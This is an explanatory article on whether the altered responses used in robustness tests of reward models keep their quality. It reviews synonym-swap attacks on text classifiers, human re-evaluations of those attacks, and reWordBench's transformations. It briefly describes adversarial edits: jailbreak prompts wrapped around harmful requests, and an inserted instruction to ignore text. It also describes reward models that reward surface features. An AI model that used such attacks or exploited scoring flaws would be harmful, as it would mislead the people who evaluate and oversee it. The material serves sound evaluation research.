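# Checking that perturbed responses keep their quality in robustness tests of reward models

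## What a robustness test assumes about the responses it alters

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that rates how good the response is. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several finished responses and to filter training data. An LLM judge also evaluates responses, but it is a general-purpose language model given a written instruction to grade a response or choose between two.

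If a reward model's scores depend on surface features, such as a stock phrase or a particular layout, the language model trained on those scores will learn to produce those features. Researchers therefore run robustness tests, in which they change the wording or layout of responses and see whether the scores hold. Each deliberate change, such as a paraphrase, a typo, or a bulleted list turned into prose, is called a perturbation. All such tests assume that the perturbation didn't change the quality of the response, or at least that the better of two responses is still better, but this assumption can be wrong.

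### How a reward model ranks two responses

Reward models are trained and tested on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, a chosen (better) one and a rejected (worse) one, and a label that records which is which. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, a widely used benchmark of such pairs. They looked for checkable reasons behind the label, such as a bug in the rejected code or a wrong fact in the rejected answer.

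Training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The probability that response A beats response B is then

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, as Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 101.5 and 100.5. Training pushes up the probability of the chosen response. The penalty for a single pair is $-\ln \sigma$ of the chosen response's lead: about 0.31 when it leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one.

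Testing uses ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. This measure is crude because it ignores the size of the margin. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a success. Random scoring gives an accuracy of 50%. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original pairs minus the accuracy on the perturbed pairs.

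The same group trained reward models on chat data and tested them on 200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, paraphrase all 400 responses. The usual kind of reward model, which has a dedicated output layer for the score, averaged 75.2% accuracy on the originals and 68.7% on the paraphrases, a drop of 6.5 percentage points, or 13 pairs in 200. Those 13 pairs are a net count, the number that went from right to wrong minus the number that went from wrong to right. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes in either direction, can therefore be much higher.

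### Keeping the old label

The inference from a drop like this to a fault in the reward model has four steps.

1. Perturb one or both responses in a preference pair.
2. Keep the old label, so that the chosen response still counts as the better one.
3. Score the perturbed responses.
4. Blame the reward model for any verdict that was right before and is wrong now.

A tester who perturbs a pair of responses, rescores it and keeps the old label assumes that the label is still correct for the new text. This may be true of some perturbed pairs and not others. Where it is false, the perturbation is invalid, and the tester may count an error when the reward model has judged the new pair correctly.

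*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method from software testing into the invariance test for language systems. The tester applies "label-preserving perturbations" to the inputs and expects the prediction to stay the same. The test is attractive because nobody has to label the new inputs, but it assumes that the perturbations do preserve the label.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the condition as a logical implication. If two inputs are related in a given way (say, one paraphrases the other), then their outputs should also be related in a given way (say, the answers agree). Outputs that violate this expectation reveal a fault only if the inputs really are related as required. When testing a program that squares numbers, the tester can expect equal results for $x$ and $-x$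 and can produce $-x$ exactly, but no program can produce a paraphrase with the same certainty.

People can measure how often the condition fails by reading the test cases. Cho and his co-authors inspected 967 apparent failures by three language models, drawn evenly across models, tasks and types of perturbation, and judged 62% of them to be real. Badly altered inputs were the most common cause of the rest. One misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Repeating a test does not show that it is valid, because a bad input stays bad on every run. When the researchers ran each failing case ten times, 46% of the false alarms from bad inputs failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults.

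In *AEON* (2022), crowd workers relabelled test cases that older tools had generated for language software and found that 44% were false alarms. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about video, had much better results. Its human audit found that single perturbations kept the correct answer in at least 99.5% of the cases that people could still answer, and that adversarial captions kept it in 94.5%. None of these studies concerns reward models, so their rates do not apply to them. But the studies do show that the rate depends heavily on the perturbation and the task, so testers cannot assume a favourable rate without checking.

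### Meaning, quality and ranking

Testers use several terms for what a perturbation is supposed to preserve, and they mean different things. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if the text asserts the same things afterwards, quality-preserving if the response answers its prompt as well as before, and ranking-preserving if the chosen response is still better than the rejected one.

Suppose a prompt asks for a rhymed couplet in iambic pentameter, and the response reads:

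> The river carries evening to the sea,
> and leaves the quiet bank to you and me.

A paraphrasing model returns: "Evening drifts seaward on the river, and the two of us have the silent bank to ourselves." The meaning is nearly intact, but the paraphrase fails as an answer to the prompt because it has lost the metre and rhyme.

A rewrite can also lower quality when the prompt makes no special demand. Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A good response is "Let the numbers be 2a and 2b, with a and b whole. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even." A faithful but muddled rewrite is "The sum is even, being 2(a + b), where this is what 2a and 2b come to, these being the even numbers, a and b being whole." The rewrite keeps every assertion, but a student would learn less from it, and a teacher would be right to mark it lower.

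Two responses can also be equally good without meaning the same thing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of questions with many equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Changing "red" to "green" in a response to that question changes its meaning but not its quality.

Ranking is more forgiving than quality. Give the proof request a rejected response that argues from one example: "2 + 4 = 6, which is even, so it always works." Now muddle both responses. Both have become worse, but one is still a proof and the other still is not, so the old label stands. In general, let $g$ be the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected response before the perturbation, and suppose that the perturbation costs the chosen response $a$ and the rejected response $b$. The chosen response stays ahead as long as

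$$a - b < g.$$

A perturbation that lowers the quality of both responses in a pair equally does not change which one is better. For this reason, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of perturbed RewardBench pairs, mainly compares rankings rather than raw scores. For example, putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, and it does so to both responses alike. The original ranking may no longer hold if the perturbation hurts the chosen response more than the rejected one, or if the two were close in quality to begin with.

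However, applying the same edit to both responses can damage one more than the other. Lambert and colleagues mention typos as an example of a clear reason to prefer one answer over another. If a response was preferred because it had no typos, a perturbation that adds typos to both responses hurts that one more and may leave no reason to prefer either. Bad paraphrasing can do the same to two correct proofs that differ only in clarity.

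What a perturbation must preserve therefore depends on what the test compares. A test that checks whether a response's score stays the same needs perturbations that preserve quality, while a test that checks whether the same response wins only needs them to preserve the ranking. Preserving meaning is not enough for either test, though it is what testers most readily ask a paraphrasing model to do.

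### Where quality slips

Most obviously, a rewrite can make a response incorrect. An edit of a few characters can make a good response dangerous, such as dropping the "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" or changing 5 milligrams to 5 grams. Subtler errors need a rule. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) includes instructions for people who compare scientific claims with their rewrites. Changing "20% better" to "25% better" fails, and so does changing it to "approximately 20% better", because the added word admits more values. In doubtful cases, the annotators ask whether any possible evidence could support one version and not the other. This test is strict for chat responses, where adding "approximately" to a casual answer would rarely make it worse, so a checker who applied it there would reject some harmless rewrites.

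Clarity is harder to check. The muddled proof above would pass that evidence test because no evidence could support the clear version and refute the muddled one.

Helpfulness changes when a rewrite adds or removes detail. A rewrite may shorten "Hold the button for ten seconds; a shorter press only dims the light" to "Hold the button to restart," which is true but will probably lead the reader to press too briefly. A paraphraser that adds a useful example to the rejected response narrows or closes the gap with the preferred one. Whether length matters depends on the grading. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing LLM judges. In its worked audit, a planning program left out perturbations that lengthen or shorten the response. The scoring rules gave credit for depth, so a change in length could legitimately change the score.

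A perturbation can also break the format or style that the prompt asked for. One group of prompts in RewardBench 2 carries constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". Changing "Whales are large sea animals" to "Whales are huge marine animals" violates that constraint, but would pass most checks of meaning. Malik and colleagues check compliance separately from quality. They test compliance with a program, then confirm by hand that obeying the constraint did not otherwise spoil the response.

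Style alone can determine which of two responses is better. *RMGAP* (2026) used language models to write prompts that suited responses in different styles. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. If the prompts were swapped, the better response would become the worse one. Annotators following the claim-comparison instructions quoted above ignore differences in tone and formality, which is sensible for checking claims against evidence but wrong for these prompts.

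### Safe by construction, or in need of a check

Some perturbations need no quality check. For example, when an LLM judge compares two responses, the tester can swap their order. Hassell and colleagues class this swap as valid by construction because it changes the responses' positions but not their text. If the judge then favours the other response, the cause is a flaw in the judge rather than a change in the responses' quality.

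Free rewriting offers no such guarantee. A generator, which is the person, program or model that writes the perturbed text, can make mistakes, so a checker, which is another person, metric or model, must decide whether the result is valid. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their GPT-4.1 paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid. The exception answered a prompt that had one correct answer, such as the name of a particular country, so rewording it could only do harm. They also had GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, check all 400, and it flagged 9. These results suggest that the paraphrases mostly kept their meaning. But GPT-5 mini was given the two responses without the prompt and asked only whether they had similar meaning. A checker with those instructions can't detect that a paraphrase has lost its metre or used a letter the prompt forbade, and each such miss can add to the accuracy drop.

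This matters less for Razin and colleagues, who wanted to know which of two types of reward model is more robust to new wording and tested both on the same paraphrases. It would matter more to someone who read the 6.5 points as the amount by which a reward model overreacts to wording. The researchers did use the prompts to remove one kind of unsuitable example, those whose prompt contained "translate" or "translation". They also planned to translate the responses into French and Spanish, and a French response to a request for a German translation makes no sense.

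Layout changes are safe only when layout isn't being graded, even though a program can make them without changing a word. MAWILE's catalogue of perturbations lists a change of response format among the edits that should leave the verdict alone, and a broken format requirement among those that should lower it. Turning a bulleted list into a paragraph could be either. The paragraph is as good as the list if the prompt was "What causes tides?", but it should score lower if the prompt was "List the causes of tides as bullet points".

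## Synonym-swap attacks on text classifiers: what re-evaluation found

Researchers tested text classifiers by swapping words before anyone tested reward models with paraphrases. A text classifier sorts texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The researchers replaced words with supposed synonyms, kept the old label, and counted every changed prediction as a mistake by the classifier. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups re-examined such tests by asking people whether the altered texts still meant the same, and found that often they did not. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), an early example, examined two leading methods of the time.

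Language models now write most perturbations, so the error rates of the older tools are a poor guide to those of current tools. Checking methods have changed less. Testers still rely on similarity scores and questions about meaning, and the re-evaluations measured how both can fail.

### How a word-swap attack works

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can change a model's answer. In text, a reader can see every altered word, so attacks on text classifiers aim for changes that preserve the meaning.

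TextFooler, a program from 2019, starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly. It ranks the words by their importance to the prediction, replaces them with near-synonyms, and stops when the predicted label changes. GeneticAttack, from 2018, also swaps in near-synonyms, but it searches by breeding a population of altered texts and keeping the most promising. The attack success rate is the share of texts for which the program finds a version that changes the classifier's label.

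To choose near-synonyms, both programs use embeddings. An embedding represents a word or a sentence as a list of numbers, arranged so that related words get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A swap goes through only if the two words are close enough. TextFooler also compares the whole text before and after the change, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that produces embeddings of sentences.

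These filters matter because the search tends to find swaps that change the meaning. TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, whatever the reason. The classifier may have misread a harmless synonym, or the new word may have reversed the reviewer's opinion, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. A good classifier ignores most harmless swaps, so the search continues until it reaches one that isn't harmless. For example, one reviewer called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and the classifier rated the review negative. When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", the classifier switched to positive, and the program recorded a success.

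### Four constraints on a fair attack

Morris and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the classifier's prediction and the altered text satisfies certain constraints, which the tester chooses to suit the purpose of the test. They sort the possible constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the meaning must stay the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
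- **Grammaticality:** the change must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- **Overlap:** the new text must stay close to the old one character by character, which rules out a line full of stray digits and symbols.
- **Non-suspicion:** the text must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows the period will suspect that someone has tampered with it.

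The last constraint matters most to an attacker who has to get a text past human readers, which a tester of reward models doesn't need to do. It still matters to the tester because "gonna" in a sonnet is also bad style, and a reward model would be right to give the sonnet a lower score.

The semantics constraint is meant to keep the label correct, because a text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label. Morris and colleagues point out an exception: if the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Prompts that ask for a particular style create the same problem for reward models.

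### Preserved meaning and similar wording

Earlier studies had also shown altered texts to people, but many asked only how similar the two versions were. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. For example, "I would recommend this dentist" and "I would never recommend this dentist" differ by one word. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, offered a ready-made form for such ratings, with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues warn that this wording makes synonym swaps look better than they are.

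The researchers asked their own workers a different question. Each worker saw both versions side by side, with the changed characters highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each example, and the researchers drew 100 successful attacks from each combination of attack and dataset. They proposed a general rule that a perturbation preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree").

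TextFooler's successes averaged 3.28, meaning people were unsure about them, and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70, which leaned towards disagreement. These averages don't show what share of the examples was invalid, since 3.28 could come from uniformly doubtful texts or from a mixture of good and bad ones. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular answer, so one person's verdict on such a pair is weak evidence.

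The attacks also damaged the grammar. LanguageTool, an automatic proofreader, found more errors after the change than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". When judges saw a mixture of original and altered film reviews, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Grammatical errors usually don't change a text's correct sentiment label, but they do make a response slightly worse, so they affect the score a reward model should give it.

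### What happened when the filters became stricter

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with the same search but stricter filters, and used human judgments to set the thresholds. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity for words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they generated examples at five sentence-level thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 examples at each. They chose 0.98, where the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also used LanguageTool to reject any swap that added an error.

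They ran both programs against BERT, a 2018 language model they had adapted to each classification task. The IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes datasets contain film reviews, and the Yelp dataset contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI and MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, TFAdjusted |
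|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

With the strict filters, attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Even then, ratings on Yelp stayed just below 4, the standard the researchers had set. They concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar, although a 90% success rate had suggested the opposite.

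The fall in attack success does not, however, measure the share of TextFooler's successes that were invalid. A strict threshold also removes good synonyms, and an attack with fewer words to choose from will fail more often even if every word it loses was a good synonym. When the researchers removed the word-level threshold and kept the other filters, attack success rose to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the sentence-level threshold raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check added less than two points. The two similarity thresholds therefore account for nearly all of the fall, so interpreting it depends on knowing how many good swaps they discard along with the bad.

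The choice of filter also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack because of its looser filter, not a better search. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches on Rotten Tomatoes with the same filters, GeneticAttack's search had the higher success rate, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with TextFooler's loose filters and 12.0% versus 10.6% with the strict ones. Similarly, if two reward model benchmarks filter their paraphrases differently, the one with the larger accuracy drop may just have worse paraphrases.

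Developers sometimes add adversarial examples to the training data to try to make a classifier more robust. TextFooler produced 7,382 such examples from 9,595 reviews, while TFAdjusted produced only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy, and adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier measurably harder to attack.

### The "real" success rate

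A more direct way to correct a success rate is to leave the attack as it is and have people throw out its invalid successes. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, did this and called the result the real attack success rate. If $s$ is the ordinary success rate and $v$ is the share of successes that people accept as keeping the meaning, then

$$s_{\text{real}} = s \times v.$$

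On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's success rate was 96.4% and its real success rate was 41.5%, so people accepted about 43% of the successes. On Yelp, the rates were 90.5% and 7.2%, so people accepted about 8%. For tweets, they accepted roughly 27% of the successes for offensive language and 39% for hate speech. Each estimate is based on 100 annotated examples.

On Rotten Tomatoes, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of reviews with TFAdjusted's strict filters and on 41.5% when people rejected the bad examples. If the second figure is roughly right, the strict filters discarded many valid examples. However, the two experiments used different classifiers, and Herel and colleagues were lenient. They asked five annotators whether the two texts had "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues advise against, and accepted any example with an average rating of at least 2.5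 on a scale from 1 to 4. The true rate for a classifier like these probably lies between the two figures.

Reporting $s$ and $v$ separately lets a reader who thinks that the annotators were too generous put in a lower $v$ and see how much of the attack's success remains. A single success rate from a filtered attack doesn't allow this, because nobody knows how many valid examples the filter blocked.

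### What similarity scores miss

Annotators are needed because embedding similarity often fails to show when a swap changes the meaning. Herel and colleagues demonstrate this by using the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare "This movie is so good" with two altered versions. Changing "good" to "bad" gave a cosine similarity of 0.90, while changing it to "tasty" gave 0.89. The opposite opinion therefore scored as slightly closer to the original than a clumsy version of the same opinion.

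The researchers trace the problem to training. Encoders of this kind learn largely by predicting words or sentences from their surroundings, so they give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar surroundings. These include antonyms as well as synonyms, since almost any sentence about a good film could be about a bad one. The researchers' own encoder, which averages embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, gave "bad" a similarity of 0.63 and "tasty" 0.95. With this encoder as its filter, TextFooler reached a real success rate of 61.4% on Rotten Tomatoes. The solution is less general than it may seem, because some of the seven classifiers had learned from reviews, where good and bad carry different labels. The researchers were also evaluating their own encoder. On Yelp, even with the new encoder, people rejected more than half of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

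A threshold is also meaningful only for the encoder that produces the scores. The 0.98 in TFAdjusted applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder, not to the Universal Sentence Encoder that TextFooler used. When Herel and colleagues combined TFAdjusted with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the attack succeeded on only 3 in 1,000 film reviews. For the same reason, comparing 0.98 with the 0.7 threshold in reWordBench, the benchmark of perturbed reward-model pairs, does not show whether 0.7 is loose or strict. Someone has to read examples near the threshold to find out.

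The score in *AEON* tackles another weakness, which is that a single changed word has little influence on the embedding of a long text. The program first finds the places where the two versions differ. Around each one it takes a patch of up to five tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the similarity between the old patch and the new. It then combines the lowest patch similarity, the average patch similarity and the similarity of the whole texts:

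$$\text{Sim} = 0.1\, s_{\text{lowest}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{average}} + 0.7\, s_{\text{whole}}.$$

The patches supply context, which can determine whether two words are synonyms. "Charged" and "indicted" are synonyms in a courtroom report, but not in a question about leaving a phone plugged in after it is "100% charged", where one of the older tools made this swap. A second score estimates how natural the new text is. The program hides each token in turn, uses a language model to estimate how probable that token is in that position, and combines the lowest probability with the average. A low score suggests that the text contains a word hardly anyone would write there.

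The researchers report that the meaning score matched human judgments with an area under the curve of about 0.74. Given a random text that people thought had kept its meaning and another that they thought had not, the score ranks the two correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on Yelp reviews (84%) and worst on pairs of questions from Quora (63%). The researchers also report a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but the area under the curve is more relevant to deciding whether to keep a particular test case. In a set of 500 apparent errors, keeping only the cases that passed both scores cut the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%.

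An entry in the 2024 CheckThat! fact-checking competition showed the widest gap between automatic and human judgments of meaning. One task asked teams to alter news articles, claims and tweets so that credibility classifiers would change their answer while the meaning stayed the same. The organisers scored meaning with BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings of similarity. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports automatic scores between 0.68 and 0.86 for the team's main methods. In manual scoring, only 11% of the examples had kept their meaning.

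One number is an average degree of similarity and the other is a share of examples, so an average of 0.8 never implied that 80% of the texts were sound. Still, anyone reassured by the automatic scores was badly misled. Lewoniewski and colleagues offer two explanations. BLEURT may be less sensitive than human annotators to small changes. It also splits a long text into sentences and averages their scores, while people judged each text as a whole. The texts averaged about six sentences. If five are untouched and score 1, and the sixth now claims the opposite and scores 0.1, the text still averages 0.85 despite being wrong.

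The competition's scoring may have made the problem worse. The official score multiplied the meaning score by the attack's success, so teams searched for texts that changed the classifier's answer and had high BLEURT scores. Such a search tends to find texts whose BLEURT scores are too high.

When the team read a sample of its own altered sentences, about half contained new false information, such as a professional athlete becoming a "professional maid". About a quarter had turned into their own negation, such as "Grease did not have a soundtrack" becoming "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% had fully kept their meaning. Most of each text was unchanged, so most of its meaning survived, but in fact-checking a single false sentence can change the correct verdict on an article. The same problem applies to reward models, which have to detect one wrong step in a long and otherwise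 good answer.

### A new meaning with the old label

The evidence so far has concerned meaning, but a test of a classifier needs only the label to stay the same, and a perturbation can change the meaning without changing the label. *AEON* gives two sentences, one about watching a nice film at home and one about watching it at the cinema. Both are positive, so a sentiment test could use the pair even though their meanings differ. But if the task is to decide whether the sentence contradicts the claim that the speaker went out for the film, the swap changes the correct answer.

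The crowd workers in that study judged meaning and labels separately. The researchers generated 8,000 test cases with four older tools, and 3,262 of them made the software under test give an unexpected answer. They drew 500 cases from these apparent errors. Three workers rated each case for consistency of meaning and for naturalness, and also did the task themselves without being told the original label. The workers judged that 71% of the cases had not kept their meaning and that 57% read unnaturally. In 44% of the cases, the workers' own answer differed from the original label, so the apparent error was a false alarm. Only 15% both kept the meaning and read naturally.

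At least 27% of the cases (71% minus 44%) had changed their meaning but kept their label, so they were poor paraphrases that still exposed a genuine error in the software. The 44% applies only to cases that had already produced an apparent error, where invalid perturbations tend to be more common, so the rate among all 8,000 may well have been lower.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger survey that, unlike most studies, included unaltered reviews for comparison. Its 378 participants marked reviews as positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of those altered by nine attacks. Participants disagreed with the expected label for about 28% of the altered reviews, but also for about 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for a difference of about 17 percentage points.

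The participants also saw the original and altered versions together and rated how well the alteration preserved the meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes"), with 2 meaning "Somehow". The average rating was 2.11. Four of the nine attacks show how much the measures can differ.

| Attack | Texts that got the expected label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Texts with new grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
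| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 16.4% |

People gave TextFooler's texts the expected label almost as often as they did the unaltered reviews, although they thought that it had preserved the meaning poorly and had added grammar errors to half of the texts. BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence, and CLARE added the fewest errors of all nine attacks. Yet people gave the expected label to only 55.4% of BAE and CLARE's texts, barely above chance. A word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning, so good grammar is not evidence that the label has survived. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of altered words had no effect on whether people gave the expected label, though larger changes made texts look more suspicious.

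How often altered text keeps its original label depends heavily on its subject. For *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks produced by twelve methods against classifiers of sentiment and abusive language, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had five workers rate each of 5,581 examples. The altered text kept its label about 81% of the time in each of the three datasets of abusive comments, but only 48% to 52% of the time in the three sentiment datasets. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". A single adjective may determine the whole sentiment of a short review, whereas an abusive comment is probably still abusive without one or two of its insults.

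The sentiment figure is much lower than the 72% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from how the two groups asked people to label the texts. Asthana and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted the label as lost if the median rating of a positive or negative text was neutral. The other survey gave people only two choices, so someone who could not understand a text would still pick the expected label about half the time. The attacks also differed.

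Label preservation is a weaker requirement than meaning preservation. The attacks met it more often, but for sentiment they still failed to preserve the label in a large share of cases. For a reward model, the ranking of the two responses takes the place of the label. Perturbation should preserve that ranking more often for pairs with a wide gap in quality, which resemble the abusive comments, than for close pairs, which are more like the film reviews.

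Checking every item by hand is possible but expensive. Asthana and colleagues contrast their collection, *TCAB*, with Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark that applies 14 attack methods to standard language tasks and contains 5,000 attacks that people have verified. In *TCAB*, people rated fewer than one attack in 250, which is enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong but not to remove the mislabeled attacks.

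### From word swaps to language-model rewrites

A current language model is unlikely to write "A grates, lanky flick" when asked for a paraphrase. Testers also use it differently from an attacker. Razin and colleagues, for example, did not keep asking GPT-4.1 for new paraphrases until a reward model changed its ranking. Without that search, nothing pushes the paraphrases towards changes of meaning, and nearly all of those the researchers read were valid. Applying the 44% from *AEON* or the 11% from CheckThat! to such a test would be far too pessimistic.

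Fluent writing makes the remaining errors harder to spot. TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which any reader can see is wrong. But "Grease did include a soundtrack" is grammatical, and only someone who compares it with the original or knows the film will notice a problem. CLARE introduced the fewest new grammar errors but had among the worst rates of label preservation, so it may be a better warning for users of language models than the less fluent tools.

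The wording of the question matters just as much when the checker is a model. Razin and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini about similarity in meaning. According to Morris and colleagues, people answer this kind of question too generously when two texts share most of their words. The effect could be smaller here, because GPT-5 mini may not have the same weakness and a full paraphrase shares fewer words with the original than a synonym swap does.

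## reWordBench: 28 transformations and a small manual check

Wu and colleagues created reWordBench to bring this kind of test from text classifiers to reward models. They altered the preference pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways, kept the old labels, and measured how far ranking accuracy fell. They took many of the edits from a toolkit that Morris, Lifland and others had built for attacking text classifiers. But they fixed each edit in advance, so reWordBench avoids the search for edits that fool a particular model, which made TextFooler's examples so poor.

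Some of the drops in accuracy were large. One reward model ranked more than 95% of the maths pairs correctly, but only 73% after the researchers changed how the responses presented their final answers. Other drops came from paraphrases and simulated typos, and it is less clear that the original label still applies after those changes.

### What the researchers changed

reWordBench sorts its 28 kinds of edit, called transformations, into three groups. Nine "controlled" transformations use fixed templates. Some wrap the prompt and both responses in quotation marks, put spaces around punctuation, or append empty phrases such as "and true is true". Others alter only the prompt, for example by encoding it in a simple cipher or by placing the chosen response above it with an instruction to ignore that text.

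Ten "naturalistic" transformations imitate noise that a reward model might encounter in use. One uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to paraphrase the prompt and the responses. Back-translation machine-translates each text into Spanish and back five times. Back-transcription converts the text to speech and then transcribes it with a speech recogniser. The rest introduce typos, replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, or delete a word.

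The last nine transformations each apply to a single subject. They reformat or annotate Python programs, swap the answer formats in maths pairs, and wrap harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to make a model drop its safety rules.

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Seven give each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. They added GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in the version of the paper published in November 2025. Among the seven scoring models, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. These results could change which reward model someone chooses, so it matters in practice whether the altered pairs are valid.

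### When the same edit harms one response more

The researchers' case for comparing rankings depends on the edit harming both responses equally. Adding quotation marks changed the models' accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points in either direction, which is consistent with this assumption.

The argument fails when one response has more to lose. The researchers illustrate their transformations with the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", which names three animals instead of two. Word deletion removes one random word from each. Two of the three words in the chosen response are animal names, so it has a 2/3 chance of losing one and no longer answering the question. Three of the eight words in the rejected response are animal names, and losing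 one of those improves it, because it then names exactly two. The chance of both happening is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{8} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

So before any filtering, a quarter of the possible deletions make the rejected response the better one, which makes the original label wrong. But this pair is unusually short, and deleting one word from a 200-word response rarely matters. None of the ten models dropped by more than 4 points under word deletion.

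Repetition protects a response from typos better than length does. Several of the typo transformations alter one character in 30% of the words. If each alteration makes its word unreadable, a fact stated in one word has a 30% chance of being lost, while a fact stated three times has only a $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, chance. A terse response is therefore at more risk than a repetitive one, and it may be the chosen response. In the paper's example, deleting characters turns the chosen response into "Dolphin and hark", which now names only one animal. The rejected response gets "incude" and "whles", but a reader can still recognise all three of its animals.

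Paraphrasing gives even less reason to expect equal harm, because the two responses don't receive the same edit. Llama-3-70B rewrites each text separately, with an instruction to keep the style and exact meaning. When it rewrites a response, its input includes neither the prompt nor the competing response. It might improve a clumsy rejected response and make a polished chosen one slightly worse, which would narrow the quality gap between them.

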